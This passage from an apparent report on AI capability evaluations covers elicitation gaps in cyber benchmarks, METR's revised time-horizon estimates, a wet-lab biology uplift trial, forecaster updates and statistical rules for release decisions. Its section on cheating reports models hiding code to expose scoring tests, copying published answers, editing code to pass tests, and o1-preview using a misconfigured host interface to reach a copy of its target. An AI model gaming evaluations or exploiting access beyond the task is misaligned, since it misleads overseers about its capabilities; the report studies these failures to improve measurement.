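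The final version's hacking scores roughly matched those of a research version without the additional safety training. This suggests the near-final version may have scored lower because its safety training made it refuse more often or handle the tasks worse, rather than because the final version had gained new skill. If so, the lower scores were partly a failure of elicitation. OpenAI kept its cybersecurity rating at "low" despite the higher scores, because the final model still solved few of the hard challenges.

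### What better tools did for GPT-4 Turbo

CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta released in 2024, tested whether language models could exploit memory errors in small programs. It concluded that the models "have a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark". A few months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran the same tests with a system called Naptime and got far higher scores from the same models.

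The original test gave a model a program's whole source code and asked for a single input that would trigger the error. The model could not write out any reasoning or test its answer before submitting it. Glazunov and Brand thought this unrealistic, because human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it. Naptime let the model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit a result for automatic checking, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

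They also reran the original prompt, which makes it possible to separate the effect of better tools from the effect of more attempts. For GPT-4 Turbo, the scores out of 1 were:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption | Memory corruption after a repair to the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
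| Original prompt with better crash detection, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better detection) | 0.32 (with better detection) |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Weak elicitation was the main cause of the low scores on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A rerun produced scores as low as the published ones, so the first result was not bad luck. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised the score only to 0.20, and all of those gains came from partial solutions. A single attempt with Naptime's tools scored 0.71.

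The memory-corruption result has several causes. Using a tool that detects memory errors more reliably doubled the single-attempt score, from 0.16 to 0.32, without giving the model any help, so the original scoring had evidently missed many crashes. With that tool in place, Naptime raised the score very little on a single attempt and much more over 20 attempts.

Some of the tasks were also too easy. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many programs contained a check that crashed on any unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. When they removed the check and repeated the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The introduction to their post still gives 0.76 as the new top score. The corrected figure supports the same conclusion about tools, but the total improvement over the original prompt shrinks from 0.60 to 0.43.

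Weaker models gained much less from the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows after 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. An evaluator who had used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a positive control would have concluded that better tools hardly mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, scored 0.26 with Naptime. Its score rose to as much as 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. Experts had designed the set-up to improve elicitation but had left out an instruction that this model needed.

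CyberSecEval 2 had also concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt computer attack and defence. Naptime did not overturn that judgement. Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, because much of the difficulty in real software is finding where to look. The estimate of near-term risk may still have been right, even though the low benchmark scores were a poor measure of capability.

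### METR's few days with o1-preview

METR's evaluation of o1-preview began with a similar mismatch between a model and its tools. According to OpenAI, METR received an early version on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. METR ran the model as an agent on long tasks in virtual computers.

With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, although it seemed better than those models at planning and at writing code in one step. After METR adapted the scaffold, for example by letting the agent choose among several options at each step, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time.

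Weak elicitation is the best explanation, because the model improved when the tools around it changed. The same adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the first scaffold suited o1-preview particularly badly. Choosing among several options also uses more computing power, which may account for part of the gain. If METR refined the scaffold on the tasks it then scored, selection could also have somewhat inflated the result.

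Even after its second result, METR declined to give an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities, because a small amount of work had produced a substantial gain and the agent still often failed in ways that looked fixable. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. The agent also made non-trivial progress on two of seven AI research tasks. This was somewhat less than the best public model achieved, though slow access to o1-preview made the comparison imprecise.

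Later reasoning models support METR's caution. OpenAI released o3 about seven months after o1-preview, and METR estimated o3's 50% time horizon at about two hours, twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This showed that reasoning models could become good agents. But OpenAI had trained o3 further, so measuring how much ability METR missed in o1-preview would have required more work on o1-preview itself.

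### METR's revised time horizons

METR has revised its own published estimates twice in 2026. In January it replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 others. It also moved to different testing software. For the seven models whose old and new estimates METR lists side by side, the 50% horizons changed as follows:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
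|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had removed or rewritten tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, so part of the revision corrected measurement errors. The new tasks probably also differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, in which case the two sets of estimates measure slightly different things and neither is wrong.

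The testing software had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with METR's previous software, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. On the new tasks, o3's time horizon was nearly the same with either software, at 116 and 119 minutes.

Six of the seven new estimates fall within the old 95% intervals, and the seventh, for the newer GPT-4 version, falls just below its interval. This is only mildly reassuring, because METR calculated those intervals to allow for a completely different set of tasks. Most of the old tasks remained in the new set, so the estimates should have moved less than the intervals allow.

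The revisions also lowered estimates for the old GPT-4 models and raised those for recent models, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A forecast that exactly matched GPT-5's old horizon would now appear a third too low. GPT-5's new horizon of about three and a half hours is still less than half of the eight hours that some people had expected by August 2025.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in the analysis, without running any new tests. The mistake affected β, the steepness of the success curve. METR's software had been choosing the curve that maximised

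(fit to the results) − β²

instead of the one that fitted the results best. The penalty favoured small values of β and made every curve too shallow. METR found that correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

Strong models changed most because METR has few tasks long enough to defeat them. The slope of the curve then largely determines where it reaches 50%. Suppose the data establish that a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is

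h = 2 × 4^(1/β) hours

which is 11.3 hours if β is 0.8 and 9.3 hours if β is 0.9. A small correction to the slope lowers the horizon by about a sixth, even though the model's results are the same. The mistake had generally made the 80% horizons too low, so the correction raised those while it lowered the 50% horizons.

Other reasonable choices would matter more than the mistake did. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction:

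- Using only the private tasks, whose descriptions and solutions METR has not published, lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Pretending that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers it to about 9 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, so a better record produces a shorter horizon.
- Adjusting for errors in the human completion times lowers it to about 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR regards this adjustment as very uncertain.
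- Combining that adjustment with the private tasks alone lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the bottom of METR's 95% interval.

METR suspects that the drop on private tasks arose because a few tasks have a large influence on the estimate, and the evidence favours that explanation over answers having leaked into the model's training data. The difference came almost entirely from four public machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere.

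Most of METR's alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so an evaluator should give somewhat more weight to the lower part of the published range. But METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions, and its longest tasks are 30 hours. If a model's estimated horizon is near that limit, its true horizon could be much longer, and evaluators couldn't tell from the data.

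### Successes that came from cheating

Cheating can cause large errors in capability estimates. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success instead of failure raised the estimated time horizon about 24-fold. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. METR found the problem before publishing, so it never had to withdraw a claim.

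The cause was clearly a faulty measurement, but the right correction is uncertain. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding these attempts instead left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a horizon this long.

Cheating usually has a much smaller effect. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI used an AI tool to search its past test records for successes that came from cheating. People then checked each case the tool found. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on the Cybench hacking exercises and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, two types of cheating accounted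 for successes in 0.1% and 0.2% of runs.

CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges by looking up published answers three times, and o3 had done so once. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to trap a server in an endless loop with one carefully designed request. The model instead flooded the server with random data, and the grader recorded a success because the server stopped responding. Several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks, and CVE-Bench's developers have since closed some of those loopholes.

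These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They are also averages across models. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by changing code to satisfy the tests without fixing the problem, which inflated its score by one percentage point. An error of that size matters little for a model that solves half the tasks, but if a model has succeeded only once or twice on a dangerous task, one false success could account for most of the concern.

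A broken task can produce a misleading success as well as a misleading failure. During one of OpenAI's hacking tests, the target computer failed to start, so the challenge could not be solved as intended. A version of o1-preview found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer from the copy's records. OpenAI could not count this as evidence of the skill being tested. But the model had found and used an unplanned route into another system, and evaluators of hacking should care about that ability. A less resourceful model would have failed the test even if it had the intended skill.

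### Why these cases cannot give a reversal rate

An evaluator can't estimate from these cases how often first results change this much, because organisations have much more reason to report a surprising change than to report that a second test agreed with the first. That frequency would be useful as the prior probability of a similar surprise.

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models held up when AISI repeated it on a larger scale. The main analysis used 70 hacking tasks and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The repeat used 96 tasks and 20 times the token budget, 50 million per attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. AISI reported this substantial check in one sentence of a footnote.

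Selective reporting can greatly distort the apparent rate of reversals. Suppose evaluators repeat 100 tests and ten results reverse. If they publish eight of the ten reversals but only nine of the 90 stable results, eight of the 17 published retests will be reversals, or 47%, when the true rate is 10%.

The choice of what to retest adds another bias. Evaluators are more likely to repeat a test whose result surprised them, and surprising results are more likely to have come from luck or a fault. They also retest leading models more often. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data, partly because some were no longer available and others had been far from the frontier. Its January table is less biased than a collection of striking cases, but it does not represent all models.

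CAISI's search of its old records is better suited to estimating an error rate because it covered successes that nobody had singled out as suspicious. However, the search was limited to one kind of error and could not reveal capabilities that the original tests had missed.

To estimate a general reversal rate, evaluators would have to choose early results before knowing which would hold, define how large a change counts as a reversal, retest them all and publish every outcome. Even then, the estimate would be rough at first. If three of 30 results reversed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 27%.

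## A full case from biology: forecasts, a trial and revised forecasts

One question about dangerous capability is whether language models help novices do laboratory virology. Forecasts, a large experiment and revised forecasts on this question are all public. Researchers call such help "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone.

The first attempts to measure how much AI models help with biological threats found little effect. In 2024 OpenAI tested 100 people on planning biological threats, and RAND, an American research organisation, had red teams write attack plans. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly in the OpenAI study, and access to a model made no statistically significant difference to the viability of the RAND teams' plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation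 in Frontier Language Models* (2026) counts only 15 teams in the RAND exercise, so it could have detected only a very large effect. The paper also lists two Anthropic trials that found no clear uplift, one with 30 experts in 2024 and one with eight people in a laboratory in 2025.

Benchmark results soon suggested a higher risk. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* had put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached roughly this level. But the benchmark questions came from experts who knew what to ask, while a novice has to work out the question, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the lab work by hand.

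### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

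The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core work of building a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used models.

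| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models being a serious hindrance or a considerable help. Two more completions in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

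Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions. They chose the sample size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the internet-only group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates had a one-sided p-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended regularly. The second figure is less convincing than it looks, because having a model may have affected who attended regularly, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

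### How pooling turned 0.79 into 1.32

Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks at once. It partially pools the effects of AI access across the tasks and accounts for differences in participants' skill. For the same outcome, completing all three core tasks, the estimated risk ratio is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), and the estimated probability that AI access helped at all is 78%.

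The estimate moved above 1 because the raw ratio depends on only nine people, while the pooled model also includes everyone who succeeded at only some tasks. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core tasks means succeeding at both cloning and virus production. Multiplying the risk ratios for those two tasks gives about 1.3.

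That multiplication assumes that successes at the two tasks overlap to the same degree in both groups, but in the trial they did not. Of the nine internet-only participants who produced virus, five had also succeeded at cloning, compared with four of the 14 virus producers who had models. The pooled model largely treats this difference as chance, which is reasonable because Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.38. But if models help people with single tasks without helping them finish the whole sequence, the figure of 1.32 is too high.

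The pooled interval is about half as wide as the raw one on a logarithmic scale. Recruiting about four times as many people would have narrowed the interval by a similar amount, although some of the extra precision comes from the model's assumptions.

The researchers decided on the pooled analysis after seeing the results. They chose among four versions by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, and the other versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so it is unlikely that they picked the version with the most striking answer. But they might not have pooled at all if more people had finished, so 1.32 deserves less confidence than the same figure from a planned analysis. It is still a better estimate than 0.79 because it uses far more of the data.

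Finer measures also favour the group with models, which had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A statistical model that allows for this puts the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

No trial of realistic size could settle the question by counting core completions. A trial with this completion rate would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.32 with a one-sided test. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the overall result, whereas success rates on some individual tasks are closer to 50%, which makes differences easier to detect.

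### What forecasters expected, and how far they moved

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report median forecasts of 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with models. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between.

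The trial contradicted the median forecast for the group with models much more strongly than the one for the internet-only group. If the true internet-only rate were 12%, five or fewer successes in 76 would happen about 9% of the time. If the true rate with models were 27%, four or fewer in 77 would happen about once in a million trials. The forecast ratio between the groups did better, since 27% divided by 12% is 2.25, which is just inside both the raw and the pooled intervals.

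Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results and one another's forecasts. They predicted the results if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7%.

The shrinkage formula can turn this change into a prior strength. If the forecasters began at 27% with a strength of m participants and then added four successes in 77, their new estimate would be

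(0.27m + 4) / (m + 77) = 0.07

which gives m = 1.39 / 0.20, or about 7. They behaved as if their original forecast was worth seven participants, and gave 92% of the weight to the trial. Had they treated the forecast as worth 77 participants, they would have ended at 16%.

A prior strength of seven corresponds to a typical forecasting error of about 16 percentage points, which is sensible for a first forecast of an experiment nobody had run before. Under this weak prior, the chance of four or fewer successes was about 7%, so the result was surprising but not implausible.

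This estimate is rough, partly because of rounding. A median of 6.5% would imply a strength of about 5, and 7.5% would imply about 9. The two medians also come from slightly different groups of people, and a group's median need not follow Bayes' rule even if every member does.

The larger problem is that the 27% forecast was for mid-2025 models and the 7% forecast was for their successors. If the forecasters thought that the true rate for the 2025 models was 6% and that newer models would add a percentage point, the implied strength falls to about 3. They would then have almost entirely abandoned their original forecast.

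The 7% forecast may have been too low for a 2026 repeat. Applying the pooled ratio of 1.32 to the internet-only rate gives 8.7%, before allowing for better models. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, but that range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how uncertain the result was. Even if the true rate were 7%, the observed rate in a new group of 77 would typically fall between about 4% and 10%.

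### Why the forecast of an outbreak changed less

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the trial, their median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

A change this small can be right, because only part of the risk depends on how well novices do with models. Suppose that this part is a share w of the total, that it is proportional to the novices' success rate, and that the new estimate of that rate is r times the old one. Then

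new risk = old risk × (1 − w + w × r)

Going from 27% to 7% makes r about 0.26. For a forecaster who starts at 0.3%, the formula gives:

| Share of outbreak risk that depends on novices using models | Outbreak risk after the trial |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28% |
| 45% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 0.10% |

The median change therefore fits someone who attributed a little under half of the risk to novices using models. There are good reasons to make that share even smaller. The total includes laboratory accidents, and trained scientists do not need the kind of help the trial measured. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and build a more difficult virus than the harmless one in the trial. The outbreak forecast was also for 2028, and models will have had three years to improve by then.

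The change was too small for anyone who had attributed most of the risk to novices with chatbots. They should have cut their estimate by about two thirds.

Forecasters can also check a revision against what they would have done after the opposite result. Before a trial, the current estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Take a forecaster at 0.3% who gave a 30% chance to a high success rate with models and would then have moved to 0.6%. A low success rate has to bring the estimate down to

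(0.3% − 0.30 × 0.6%) / 0.70 = 0.17%

The 30 people who did not change their estimates were consistent only if a high success rate would also have left their estimates unchanged, or if other news during those three months had raised their estimates.

Some of them probably would have changed their forecasts. Given a hypothetical 2026 repeat in which 25% of the group with models and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, the median outbreak forecast was 0.7%. With 50% success it was 1.3%, and with 5% it was 0.3%. Anyone who followed this pattern and expected 27% success before the trial should have cut their outbreak forecast by more than half, from about 0.75% to about 0.34%. The actual median forecast before the trial was 0.3%.

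Medians from different questions can come from different people, so this does not prove that any individual was inconsistent. Parry and colleagues could check this by comparing each forecaster's answers. Forecasters also disagreed by far more than the size of the revision, since the middle half of the original outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%.

### Newer models, skilled users and later trials

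One objection to relying on the trial is that its models are now old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this objection by re-examining the participants' conversations and notebooks from the cloning task. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen the right DNA fragments. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% implied by the original count.

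Choosing fragments is purely computational, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task, twice the actual number. Core completions might then have doubled too, to around 10%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got the design right may also have been more careful at the bench. The analysis is still a good reason to raise the forecasters' 7%, since they did not have it when they made their forecast.

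The age of the models does not explain the gap between benchmarks and the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices solve biology problems on a computer, with or without models from the same period, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

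Nearly the same models therefore gave a large benefit on computer-based tasks and at most a modest one in laboratory work. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does.

The on-screen study also found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were leaving some of the models' ability unused, a human elicitation gap. Active Site's participants may have done the same. Two in five of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. However, participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Somebody with months to practise might still get more out of a model than a volunteer with four hours of training.

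Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder for novices. But completion rates for cloning and virus production were low, so basic skills did not get most people through the whole sequence in eight weeks.

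The trial provides very little evidence about experts. A trained biologist needs less help than a novice but is better at spotting wrong answers and asking the right follow-up questions, so AI could benefit the biologist either less or more. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, stresses that it directly addressed only one threat, novices doing lab work. Studies of expert teams will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Until such studies are done, the results from 153 novices should hardly change an evaluator's estimate of the risk from experts.

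Repeating the novice trial is more practical. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, because they take too long to fit in before a release.

Developers have instead run smaller trials, mostly of planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a trial in which Anthropic reported 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold from Claude Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

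In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described another small trial, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either a new model, Beam, or Kimi K3. The novices did not know which model they were using, and an expert scored their plans. Beam's group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and one outlier had a large influence. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish this, because it did not measure how the novices would have done without either model.

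## When the evidence is enough to act on

After 20 failures with a working set-up, there is a 20% chance that the model the red team tested is above the developer's level of concern. Whether the developer should release it also depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

### The release rule

Releasing a dangerous model is one possible mistake, and holding back an acceptable one is the other. The loss ratio, L, is the cost of the first divided by the cost of the second. If P is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has the lower expected cost when

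P × (cost of a dangerous release) ≤ (1 − P) × (cost of an unnecessary delay)

Rearranging this gives P / (1 − P) ≤ 1/L, so the odds of danger must be no higher than 1/L. The odds after a test are the prior odds, O, times the likelihood ratio of the result. Kaur therefore derives this condition for releasing a model after a null result:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O)

If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials when comparing a harm rate of 1% with 0.5%, and 92,097 when comparing 0.01% with 0.005%. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical limit. For harms too rare to test within that limit, Kaur advises developers to state that they cannot certify the model with clean runs and to name the other evidence they rely on.

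The loss ratio and the prior change the number of trials as follows, for a harm rate of 1% compared with 0.5%:

| Prior probability of danger | Clean trials needed, L = 100 | Clean trials needed, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,133 | 1,590 |
| 50% | 915 | 1,372 |
| 10% | 478 | 936 |
| 1% | 2 | 460 |

Making the loss ratio L ten times larger adds about 457 trials in each row, whereas making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number of trials by ten. Two people who disagree widely about L may therefore agree on roughly the same test size. In the bottom row, a developer that starts out 99% sure its model is acceptable needs almost no testing at L = 100, so an outsider should ask how the developer arrived at that prior.

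Choosing L requires judgement, and the developer has a stake in the choice. The developer bears most of the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will tend to choose a smaller L than the public would.

With L at 100, the developer should release the model only if the probability of danger is below about 1%. The current 20% would be low enough only if L were 4 or less. If the team were certain that the set-up worked, 55 failures in a row would bring the probability below 1%. But if there was even a 1% chance at the start that the set-up was faulty, the probability never drops below about 20%, however many failures follow. The team therefore also needs a positive control.

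### Safeguards as a third choice

Developers can also release a model with stronger safeguards. Let an unnecessary delay cost 1 unit and a dangerous release 100. Suppose the safeguards cost 0.2 units, because they block some legitimate users, and prevent 98% of the harm. At a 20% probability of danger, the expected costs are:

- 20 units for releasing the model as it is
- 0.8 units for holding it back
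- 0.6 units for releasing it with safeguards

On these figures, safeguards are the best choice for any probability of danger between about 0.2% and 27%, so the developer can choose them without knowing much about the model's capability.

The decision does depend on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only 90% of the harm, the expected loss from the third option rises to 2.2 units, and holding the model back becomes the best choice. The red team might therefore inform the decision more by attacking the safeguards than by running more capability tests.

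### Caution in the decision or in the estimate

When evaluators add a safety margin to the probability of danger instead of to the decision, they change the loss ratio without saying so. If three people in turn double the odds of danger, the odds rise eightfold, and a company that meant to use a loss ratio of 100 is in effect using 800.

An inflated probability is also wrong for every other use. The developer may need the same estimate to decide which danger to test next, and overstating one risk takes time away from testing another. Nobody can learn from a forecaster's record if the forecasts were never meant to be accurate.

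Deliberately conservative estimates can still be justified when an evaluator can defend a limit but not a best guess, as is often true of the false-alarm rate, q0. Kaur recommends using an upper bound on q0 when it cannot be estimated, because this understates the strength of a null result. If a campaign catches 90% of dangerous models and q0 is at most 50%, a null result has a likelihood ratio of at most 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. The true ratio might be 0.11, but the developer can safely claim only a fivefold reduction in the odds that the model is dangerous.

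Conservative conventions also help when the person making the estimate wants a particular answer. A regulator that cannot check a company's prior may do better to require a worst-case bound than to accept a best estimate. But the bound should be labeled as a bound and appear next to the best estimate, so that the next person to use it doesn't add another safety margin.

### When another round of tests is worth its cost

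A further test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. Evaluators can check this before running it.

Suppose the developer can only release the model or hold it back. An unnecessary delay would cost $10 million and a dangerous release $1 billion, so L is 100. If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the developer should hold it back, at an expected cost of $8 million.

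The developer could pay for a new campaign that catches 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the probability of danger falls from 20% to 2.7%. That is still above 1%, so the developer would hold the model back whatever the campaign found, and running it would not help with this decision.

Two independent campaigns have a 65% chance of both finding nothing. If they do, the probability of danger falls to 0.3%, which is low enough for release. Running both reduces the expected cost from $8 million to about $3.5 million, even after counting the dangerous models that both campaigns miss. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to $4.5 million for both campaigns, including the cost of the time they take.

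This depends on the second campaign being able to catch what the first one missed. If the second would also miss half of the dangerous models that the first missed, for example because both teams use the same tools, two campaigns that find nothing leave a 1.5% chance that the model is dangerous. The developer would still hold the model back, so the two campaigns together would also be worth nothing. Paying for a different kind of test is usually better than paying for a repeat.

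### Stopping when the results look safe

Testing often ends when the results look good enough. Suppose a red team patches the model after every successful attack and restarts its count. It stops once 29 attacks in a row have failed, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate below 10%. If the patches do nothing and the true rate stays at 10%, 29 attacks chosen in advance have only a 5% chance of all failing. But the chance of 29 failures in a row somewhere in 100 attacks is 35%.

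Counting only the final run of failures also leaves out evidence. Suppose the model succeeded five times in its first 41 attempts and then failed 29 times in a row. Starting from a Beta(2,8) forecast, updating on only the 29 failures gives a 10% chance that the success rate is above 10%, while using all 70 attempts gives 31%. If the patches worked, the earlier attempts were made on a different model and should count for less, but the team needs some evidence of that besides the 29 failures.

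Bayesian and frequentist statisticians disagree about whether the stopping rule matters when a red team reports every attempt. *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963) argues that it does not. Five successes in 70 attempts produce the same posterior whether the team planned 70 attempts or stopped when it liked the results. If the prior is right, a developer that releases models only when the probability of danger is below 1% can expect fewer than 1% of its released models to be dangerous, no matter when it stops testing.

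A frequentist instead asks how often the whole procedure would pass a dangerous model, and checking the results repeatedly can raise that rate a great deal. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that the false-positive rate of an ordinary significance test rises from 5% to about 14% if the analyst checks the data five times and stops at the first significant result, and to about 19% with ten checks.

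Both answers are correct, but the Bayesian one relies on the prior, as does Dawid's argument about selection. An evaluator with only five past forecasts should want some protection that still works if the prior is wrong.

Medical researchers have the most experience with stopping studies early. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. The relative risks in the stopped trials were, on average, 0.71 times those in the others. If the completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, a typical stopped trial would have reported a cut of about 43%. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and formal stopping rules did not remove it.

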